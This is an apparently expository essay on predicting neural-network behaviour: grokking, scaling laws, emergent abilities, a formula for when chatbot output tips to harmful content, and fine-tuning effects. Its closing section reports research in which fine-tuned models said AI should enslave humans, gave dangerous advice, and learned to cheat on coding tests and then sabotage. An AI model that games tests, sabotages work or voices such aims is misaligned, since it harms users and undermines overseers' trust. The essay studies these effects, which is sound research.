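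The practical advice is to start near χ = 1. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Half the time their slope is 1, and otherwise it is 0, so χ is σ²/2 and setting σ² = 2 gives χ = 1. Kaiming He and colleagues had reached this value in 2015 by a related argument, and it became a standard setting. Schoenholz and colleagues also predicted that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, removes the critical point altogether. In their tests, switching off just 1 per cent of neurons meant that networks deeper than about 100 layers could not be trained.

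That work covered only simple networks in which every neuron connects to all those in the next layer. In a transformer, the text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attention layer updates the numbers that represent each token by mixing in those of other tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, extended the theory to transformers using a model of disordered magnets. If the initial attention weights are too small, every token attends equally to all the others, and they become indistinguishable. If the weights are too large, each token attends to a few others picked at random. The change between the two is sharp only for infinitely long texts. Strong skip connections, which carry each token's old representation past the attention layer, keep the tokens distinguishable when the weights are small. Giorlandino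 and Goldt calculated which settings of a 60-layer transformer should be trainable and tested two from each regime, and the settings they expected to fail did fail.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, looked for similar phases in trained models. They described each layer by two numbers, which measure how easily one can tell which document a token came from and in how many directions the tokens of one document vary. Most of the 156 networks with random weights drifted towards collapse or noise as text passed through them, and the size of the weights determined which. Eight trained models from five families all entered the same small region early on and stayed there. Their positions typically differed by a factor of about 1.2, compared with factors of 2 to 25 for the random networks.

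Song and colleagues interpret the training of one model with 1.4 billion weights as a phase transition between these two kinds of behaviour. The similarity between the models is striking, but calling the change a phase transition seems premature. Song and colleagues drew the boundary around where trained and untrained networks happened to end up, and the two groups overlap in a wide band. Physicists would want to see that band narrow predictably as networks get deeper, as the percolation threshold does on larger grids.

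### Grokking

Some networks appear to finish learning and then, much later, suddenly improve. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. They trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders, such as division modulo 97, using half of the table for training and the rest for testing. One network memorised its half within about 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to get the other half right.

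In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had grokked addition modulo 113. It had learned to represent each number as an angle on several circles and to add the angles using trigonometric identities. This discovery let them measure how well the network performed throughout training with only the relevant frequencies, and how well it performed without them. The trigonometric method began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data and grew steadily, while the test score barely moved. The score jumped only after about 9,400 passes, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

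So the sudden improvement had a gradual cause. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already worked out how the trained network did the task. Someone watching a network learn an unfamiliar task would not know which frequencies or other features to look for.

A common explanation of grokking is that networks learn to memorise quickly, but memorising needs larger weights than the general method, which they learn more slowly. Most training includes weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights and so eventually favours the general method. Memorising more data requires larger weights, so Vikrant Varma and colleagues predicted in 2023, and confirmed by experiment, that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if it was trained further on a small enough part of the data.

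Weight decay isn't essential for grokking, however. In 2025 Lucas Prieto and colleagues showed that without weight decay, rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can stop learning before the network generalises. When they used a more stable formula for the network's output, the network grokked without weight decay.

### Learning in stages

Networks can also learn suddenly without memorising anything first. Andrew Saxe and colleagues explained one way in 2013, using networks without nonlinear units. Suppose two weights a and b act one after the other, and their product p = ab has to reach a target s. If they start equal and the steps are small, gradient descent on ½(s − p)² gives

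dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

Learning is slow at first because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. With s = 1 and p starting at one millionth, p reaches 10 per cent of its target at t = 5.8 and 90 per cent at t = 8.0. With s = 2 it takes about half as long. A network with many such pairs therefore learns the strongest patterns first, in a series of jumps separated by plateaus.

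Daniel Kunin and colleagues extended this picture in 2025 to two-layer networks with nonlinear units, where groups of neurons lie dormant and then activate one after another. For addition with remainders, their theory predicts that a network learns the frequencies in order from strongest to weakest. The theory is more useful for prediction than Nanda's measures because it starts from the task rather than the finished network, but so far it covers only simple tasks and designs.

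The step size, or learning rate, also affects such jumps. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) studies a network that first learns how common each answer is, and only after a delay learns how the answer depends on the input. With 5,000 training examples, every run learned this dependence at learning rates up to 0.01. With 36,000 examples, every run learned it only at rates up to 0.001. Doubling that rate made the delay about six times longer in one case. None of the 24 runs near the limit that made the transition later reversed it.

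Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, takes a different approach. It asks how much room there is around a solution. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. For a single weight, λ is ½ if the loss is w² and ¼ if it is w⁴, because the second valley has a flatter bottom. An ideal Bayesian learner with n examples favours the solution with the lowest value of

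nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complicated one has L = 0.05 and λ = 50. The simple one wins until n reaches about 8,100, and then the complicated one takes over. The preference switches abruptly, as in a phase transition, although nothing changes except the amount of data.

The theory's weak point is that it describes how an ideal Bayesian learner changes with the amount of data, whereas networks are trained in steps by gradient descent. In work first posted in 2024, Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues tested whether λ is still informative by estimating it throughout the training of a language model with about three million weights. Its rises and falls divided the run into stages that matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and later how to continue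 a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. The loss curve showed little sign of most of these changes. Unlike Nanda's measures, λ can be used without knowing in advance what the network will learn, but it doesn't reveal what has changed.

There is still little evidence from large models. In 2025 Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights that saw most of its training data only once. They found it, but different groups of texts went from memorised to generalised at different times, so the overall loss showed no jump. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the routes for different texts became more alike as the model generalised, even after the loss on those texts had levelled off. Li and colleagues could therefore track generalisation from the routes alone, without a test set.

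## Predicting what larger models will be able to do

AI developers depend on the overall loss being smooth, as it was for OLMoE. Before a large training run, engineers train a series of much smaller models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their final losses, and extrapolate it to the size they plan to build. The curve forecasts the average loss well, but most people would rather know whether the model will be able to add, write software or prove theorems.

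### The curve that engineers extrapolate

The loss of a language model is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of training text and the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Within a wide range, it hardly mattered how wide or deep the network was. A common form of the law is

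L = L∞ + A C^(−α)

where C is the compute and L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute would remove, since nobody can predict every next word. A and α come from fitting the curve to finished runs.

The exponent α is usually small. Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.076 for the number of weights, using a version of the law without a floor. Using ten times as many weights therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the slope differs between experiments, so the law is a local description of the data and not a universal theorem.

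The first big correction came in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, and several companies did. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that the model and its data should grow at the same rate. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. By this formula, having too few weights adds 0.05 to its loss and seeing too little text adds 0.25. The new model, Chinchilla, used about the same compute for 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, so its loss is lower although it is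 a quarter of the size.

Both groups had smooth curves that fitted their own runs. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count weights and how carefully to tune the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show how much tuning matters. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings, such as learning rate, at each model size, they could not find a usable law. They found a rough one with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, and the share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 8 per cent at 4 million weights to 28 per cent at 134 million.

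Long extrapolations can work. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But the choice of formula matters. Li and Maddison found in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) that Hoffmann's formula fitted the original Chinchilla data well, but did noticeably worse when they fitted it to the runs that used less compute and predicted runs with up to 50 times more. Their alternative treats training as noisy gradient descent on a parabola with very many directions. It predicted losses for models of up to 2 billion weights, at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it.

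The floor is the least certain part of a long extrapolation. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves were close together near the data but had very different floors. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, the floor rose from 1.69 to about 1.82. That increase is about half of Chinchilla's loss above the old floor, which is about 0.25.

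### Why an average can be smooth when its parts are not

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares a language model's loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average loss barely changes.

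Eric Michaud and colleagues turned this idea into a simple mathematical model in 2023. They assumed that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, that a network learns each one all at once, from most to least useful, and that the k-th skill matters in proportion to k^(−1−a). Once the network has learned n skills, the remaining loss is the sum over all the later ones, which is roughly proportional to n^(−a), a power law. With a = 0.1, the thousandth skill accounts for only about one ten-thousandth of the loss that remains, so the curve looks smooth even though the network learns each skill suddenly. Someone with the exact curve could work out how many more skills a larger model would have, but not what they would be.

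Nobody has shown that the abilities of large models divide so neatly. But the calculation proves that loss can fall smoothly even when abilities appear suddenly, so the success of scaling laws is not evidence against sudden abilities.

### The jumps of 2022

The most quoted jump is in GPT-3's three-digit addition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

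In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected 137 abilities of this kind. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had no major change in design, also failed with 62 billion weights but succeeded with 540 billion.

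Wei and colleagues stressed that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher first did well at 280 billion weights and Chinchilla at 70 billion. They also noticed that on six of the tasks, the loss was improving even while accuracy stayed near chance.

### The metric argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a paper of 2023, built an explanation on that last observation. Suppose each token of an answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. An answer of m tokens is then entirely right with probability p^m. For answers of five tokens this gives:

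| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 2 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

As the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the share of correct answers rises tenfold. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model in the first row would score zero on a 100-question test nearly 80% of the time.

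Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems, and its improvement with size looked much steadier when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they used more test questions, even the smaller versions did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that others had listed appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other requires the model to give the right choice the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in the results of small image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

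This shows that a jump in a score need not reflect a jump in the network. It leaves several things unexplained, including why the chance of getting each token right rises when it does. People who ask for a sum also want the whole answer to be right. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that a model answering 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object that the automatic search for jumps in BIG-Bench was too strict, because it would not have counted scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent at four successive model sizes.

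Multiple-choice questions are a better test of the argument because each answer is a single token, so errors cannot compound. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tracked models' performance on MMLU and a Chinese exam during training. They measured the probability of the right choice and the Brier score, both of which give partial credit. Performance still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain value.

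Berti and colleagues describe an even clearer case from 2025, in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the network memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The loss also changed sharply at that share. The proposed reason is that a network with limited capacity lowers its loss more by storing common patterns than rarer facts, until those facts become worth the space. So the metric argument explains many of the early examples, probably including much of the addition result, but not all sudden gains.

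### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

If the metric argument covered everything, forecasting would be fairly easy, because forecasters could extrapolate the smooth quantity and then convert it into a score. Meta did this in 2024 for its largest Llama 3 model on a set of school science questions, predicting the loss on the correct answers from the compute and then the accuracy from that loss. The forecast was only slightly too low, although Meta extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute.

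Converting per-token accuracy into exact-answer accuracy becomes unreliable for long answers. If an answer has 100 tokens, getting 98 per cent of tokens right gives 13 per cent of answers right, and 99 per cent gives 37. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that, on a word-unscrambling task, the conversion back to exact answers is too noisy to be useful. Flat average scores can also mislead. On some tests, as models get larger, their scores on hard questions fall before rising, while their scores on easy ones rise and then dip. These trends offset each other in the average until both move in the same direction.

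Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. Small changes in the setup could also alter the result. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

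The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of tasks and models, and it would probably change with a wider range of model sizes. One reading test seemed to have no trend in a study of models with similar losses, but a trend appeared in a study of more varied models. Still, a forecaster cannot know in advance whether a new task will be predictable.

Forecasts from loss work best when the training data stay the same. The 2026 paper on small-scale experiments relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have about equal abilities if they learned from the same data, even if their sizes and designs differ. An engineer can therefore compare two network designs just by comparing their losses. This method doesn't work for comparing training datasets, which is a serious gap because developers improve their models partly by improving the data. Berti and colleagues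 cite two models that had the same loss but very different abilities on text that differed from their training data.

### What a single training run hides

Most scaling curves use one training run per size because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, identical except for the random seed, which determines details such as the initial weights. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that failed. The groups stayed separate under a continuous score based on loss.

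The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, although individual curves jumped. If 30 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 70 per cent at the next, a laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 49 per cent chance of seeing failure followed by success, and would probably report a sudden new ability. It also has a 9 per cent chance of seeing the ability disappear. Successful runs did appear abruptly once the networks had three layers, but this real threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

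Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took an already trained model with half a billion weights, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. When a tenth of the new training data came from MMLU-style questions, the runs again split into two groups, while a model three times larger passed every time. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because the failing runs mainly lacked the ability to answer in the required format.

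Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in models trained from scratch. They used the Pythia models, which come with ten seeds per size and saved copies from throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but all ten models did at each of the 160 and 410 million weight sizes. The timing varied a lot between seeds, but larger models learned the task earlier on average.

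Sudden changes can also have predictable timing. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) covers the parts of a network that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The number of training steps before they form is roughly proportional to

B^(−0.47) C^(−0.59)

where B is the number of text samples per step and C is their length. Doubling the length brings the change forward by about a third. In the six setups with three seeds each, the timing typically varied by between 2 and 16 per cent. The Pythia result may look more random because continuing a particular sequence takes several such parts working together.

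A forecaster can therefore sometimes make a statistical prediction about an ability even when the outcome of a single run is uncertain. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between many models. Berti and colleagues describe a study of more than 5,000 models from public leaderboards that found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. But if each family of models jumps at its own size, the average over many families will be gradual, so the study cannot rule out jumps within individual families.

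### Is a sudden score a phase transition?

Wei and colleagues compared these jumps to phase transitions. Krakauer and colleagues think the comparison misuses the idea of emergence, which for them requires a new and shorter description of what happens inside the system. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

| Condition | What it means | A possible example in a neural network |
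|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More parts of the same kind lead to a new internal organisation with a short description | A language model acquires an internal structure for syntax as its loss drops |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, leads to a new organisation | The weights of an image network change from one statistical pattern to another at a particular size |
| Compression | The system uses compact internal representations to work better | A network that has seen only lists of moves in the board game Othello represents the board |
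| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks for the regularities in its data | Units in some transformers respond to abstract features |
| Generalisation | Abilities from one task solve different ones | A model trained on text continues a series of numbers from a physical system |

They also distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple and nearly identical parts produce complicated behaviour that nobody put into them, as in a fluid, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which systems such as brains, economies and language models absorb a great deal of structure from their surroundings. Training adjusts every weight of a language model separately to fit an enormous amount of text, so the model's complicated behaviour may just reflect complicated input. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to show that something has emerged.

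A test score cannot settle whether a larger model's new ability is emergent. Water has distinct phases and a single control parameter, temperature, whereas nobody has identified the phases of an ability, and "scale" combines billions of weights with a vast and varied body of text. Krakauer and colleagues add that a computer program may be useless until someone adds its last loop, and then work at once, but this sudden success doesn't make the result emergent. McKenzie similarly notes that nobody has established that discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. The flow of a lattice gas, for example, is emergent but involves no jump.

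The objection is sound for scores, but some researchers have examined what changes inside the models. Baherwani and colleagues compared the last copy of a model saved before an ability appeared with the first saved afterwards. They took the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each of the others, from the 16 most influential attention heads in the later copy and inserted them into the earlier one. This gave the earlier copy most of the missing ability. On the sequence task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to find what should be copied, and the model needed both.

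Berti and colleagues suggest asking whether a compact mechanism accompanies the ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether one can predict the behaviour from the mechanism while ignoring the individual weights. The Pythia experiment answers the first two questions well, but not the third, because the rest of the network was still active and nobody has a short theory of how it would respond to a new prompt.

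The small network that grokked addition modulo 113 comes closer to meeting the full standard. Its training data contained sums and their answers, but not the trigonometric method it learned to use. Some networks therefore do reorganise internally. Researchers do not know whether this accounts for most of the jumps in large models, because they have not examined most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list in this way.

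### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI test scores. The best model at the time scored 7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters' central prediction for June 2022 was 13 per cent, but the actual score was 50 per cent. Google reached that score by training a model on more mathematical text, having it reason step by step and taking the most common of many answers. A curve based on model size would not have accounted for any of these changes.

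The pattern has continued. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, and predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July.

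The revenue forecast was only about half a year late. The FrontierMath forecast looks much worse, partly because test scores stay low while nearly all the problems are too hard, then climb quickly once models reach the right level. A forecaster who is wrong by some months about ability can therefore be wrong by 60 points about a score. These forecasts also cover a single period of fast progress, so their errors are not independent and do not prove that the next forecasts will also be too low.

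Extrapolating from compute would not have fixed the problem. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, so outsiders who plotted ability against those estimates attributed gains to compute that came from better algorithms.

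Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 achieve as much as about 2 × 10²⁸ would have with 2023 methods. A scaling law fitted in 2023 describes only that year's methods, so anyone who used it to forecast a 2026 model with the same compute as a 2023 model would have predicted no progress.

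Algorithmic progress is harder to extrapolate than compute, because companies announce data centres years ahead but can't schedule discoveries. Discoveries also require compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to Lourie and colleagues, developers now spend more on experiments than on the final training run, so a forecast that counts only the operations in that run leaves out most of what a laboratory spends on improving its next model.

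## Predicting how models behave in use, alone and in groups

Knowing what a model can do is not enough to predict what it will do. A chatbot that can give sound medical advice may do so for an hour and then encourage a dangerous idea. If a model always picks the most likely next token, anyone with the weights can run it to find its exact output, but this gives no advance warning. Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so developers usually try to predict how often bad answers will occur, or what kind of change would make them common.

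### A formula for when answers turn bad

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, the physicists Johnson and Huo (2025) looked for a shortcut by deriving an exact formula for when a single attention head's output switches from good content to bad. The head represents each piece of text as a vector, or list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is large when both vectors are long and point the same way.

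*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) gives an example in two dimensions. The prompt is A = (0.4, −0.3), good content is B = (0.8, 0) and bad content is D = (0.9, 0.5). At each step the attention head averages the vectors so far, giving more weight to those whose dot product with the latest vector is larger. The next output is whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with this average.

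At first the average is A. The first output is good because A·B = 0.32 is greater than A·D = 0.21. The head then averages A and B with weights proportional to e^0.32 and e^0.64, or about 42 and 58 per cent. Good content scores 0.50538 against this average and bad content scores 0.50546, so the second output is bad. Every later output is also bad, because D matches itself better than it matches B.

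The switch happens because B·D is 0.72 while B·B is only 0.64. Good content matches the bad vector better than it matches itself, so every good output brings the switch closer. For a prompt made up of the pieces P₁, P₂ and so on, the number of good outputs before the switch is

n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) e^(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. T is an effective temperature that sets how evenly the head spreads its weights. The top line is the prompt's initial lead for good content, and the bottom line is how much of that lead each good output uses up. With T = 1 and the prompt A, the formula gives 0.998, so there is one good output. If B·B were larger than B·D, good output could instead be an attractor and continue indefinitely.

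The exact count here is sensitive to small changes. Changing A to (0.4, −0.31) raises the result to 1.04, which rounds up to two good outputs. Other content in the prompt also matters. With the prompt A, C, C, A, there is one good output if C is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, and there are four if C is (−0.2, −0.2). Words unrelated to the topic have dot products near zero with both B and D, so they have almost no effect. Johnson and Huo concluded in 2025 that being polite to a chatbot makes no real difference to when it tips, though they had not tested this on a language model.

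### How well the test supports it

Real models have many heads and layers. Johnson and Huo treat them as one effective head and take the vectors from the second-to-last layer. To get B and D for a question, they average the vectors of six good phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and of six bad ones, such as "The Earth is flat". In their 2026 paper, they tested six models with 124 to 410 million weights on three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people.

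That makes 18 combinations of model and question. The formula correctly predicted whether the output would turn bad immediately or later in 16 of them. Always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13, or 72 per cent. A forecaster with that accuracy would get 16 or more right about 9 per cent of the time, so the formula's advantage is less clear than the paper's comparison with a coin toss suggests. The 18 cases are also not independent, since they involve only three questions and three families of models.

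A more serious problem is that the prediction and the outcome partly use the same measurement. Johnson and Huo let the model produce one token, and predict an immediate switch if the model's state then matches D at least as well as B. They record an immediate switch under the same condition, so every prediction of one comes true. If both scores use this measure, only the five cases in which the switch was not immediate test the formula, and the formula predicted three of them correctly.

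Johnson and Huo also ran a check that doesn't depend on the vectors. They had the chatbot Claude label each sentence the models wrote as good or bad, and people who did the same agreed with every label. In 16 of the 18 cases, the labels and the vectors agreed on whether bad content appeared. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so its vector looks bad although the sentence is true. This is a worrying weakness in a safety monitor, because good warnings often name what they warn against.

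"Bad" also included off-topic and garbled sentences, which models this small produce often. So the test offers some evidence that the vectors can predict whether a small model goes wrong at once or later. It does not show that they can predict the exact output or how often a chatbot gives harmful answers.

### Does it extend to large models?

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. Pythia-12B adds only three cases and was not trained as a chatbot. They also found that the model's lean towards bad content grew about 400-fold between its early and last layers on a flat-Earth question, but only 25-fold on a question about the capital of France. In the first few layers, the state briefly leaned towards the good answer, so the words of the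 question alone don't determine the switch.

Under further approximations, the model's position between good and bad content follows the logistic map with added noise. Johnson and Huo looked for the map's regimes by sampling more randomly from Pythia-12B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On a flat-Earth prompt, the output went from frozen to irregular to noisy, with some reversals in Llama. That fits the map, but almost any theory would predict noisier output from more random sampling.

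Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, replaced their one-head model with a theory of many layers. In this theory, output turns bad when the prompt's share of the model's state falls below a threshold. In the two-dimensional example, the threshold is 42.11 per cent and the share after one good output is 42.07 per cent, so the next output is bad. Extra layers delay the switch by keeping more of the prompt in the state. They acknowledge that the one-head model was a massive simplification and that the new theory doesn't cover every way language models fail.

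Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that the journal *Patterns* published a version of the work on 8 October 2026. According to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases across seven models. The May preprint gives the same score after excluding two borderline cases, so this is probably the same test.

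Europa Press also describes an experiment in which the same questions produced only bad answers when asked in one order and only acceptable answers in another. The formula adds up one term for each earlier piece of text, so a fixed set of pieces gives the same total in any order. It can explain the result only indirectly, through the model's replies, which become part of the conversation. A bad early reply can make later ones worse.

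The evidence from commercial chatbots is much weaker, because outsiders cannot measure their internal vectors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each and found harmful content in 53 per cent of the 1,200 answers, with rates that varied by subject. Johnson and Huo say this variation matches their formula, but many other explanations would also predict it. In the center's later study of ten chatbots, the share of harmful answers ranged from 31 to 100 per cent. All ten rely on attention, so the difference must come from something else, such as their training or safety filters. The formula could include the effect of training through the vectors, but nobody has measured these for the ten chatbots.

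Johnson and Huo also analysed more than 207,000 chatbot replies to 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The share of bad content earlier in a conversation was the best predictor of another bad reply, while the conversation's length hardly mattered. However, the analysis used message labels and no vectors, and a conversation about a delusion would contain bad content both early and late even if the formula were wrong. In the simplest version of the theory, a model that has turned bad stays bad, but in these conversations the correlation between one reply and the next was only 0.09, though clearly above chance.

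The mechanism is therefore real in a single attention head and plausible in small models, but Johnson and Huo have not shown that it predicts harmful answers from modern chatbots. The method may be worth developing because comparing a model's state with two stored vectors takes very little computing and, unlike warnings based on critical slowing down, doesn't need a long record of past behaviour. A fair test would use chatbots with public weights, make each forecast before the chatbot replies, and have people who don't know the forecasts judge the replies.

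### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can change how the model behaves in every conversation. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics, yet the resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice to people who asked harmless questions.

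It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and about 6 per cent of the time on a wider set. The original GPT-4o never did so on the eight questions. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the code itself was not enough to cause the change, which apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

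Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed AI safety researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising. This suggests they had no theory that predicted even the kind of behaviour, let alone its frequency.

Several explanations followed within months. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice, in models with as few as half a billion weights. They could train a model to give bad medical advice without becoming worse on other subjects only when they added a penalty for changing its behaviour on those subjects. The general solution, which amounts to giving bad advice about everything, fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one. This resembles the common explanation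 of grokking, in which smaller weights favour the general method.

A group at OpenAI looked inside the models and found a pattern of activity that it called a "toxic persona", which was also active when models read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. The pattern also became more active when only a small share of the fine-tuning data was bad, before behavioural tests detected any change. Developers could therefore use it as an early warning if new kinds of misbehaviour involve the same pattern.

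Researchers have also tried to detect the change as a transition during training. Turner and colleagues restricted the fine-tuning to a single adjustable direction in one layer, and that direction turned abruptly over a short stretch of training. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, used a language model to score the outputs for properties such as alignment and wordiness throughout the fine-tuning. Behaviour changed later than the peak in gradient size would suggest. That peak could be an early sign of a change, but it does not show which behaviour will change.

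In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar change in a model that had not been trained on deliberately bad examples. They gave the model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by trial and error on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, it also did sharply worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour, including sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there prevented most of the wider damage, although it still cheated. Someone who knew about Betley's result with the computer security class could have guessed that this would help.

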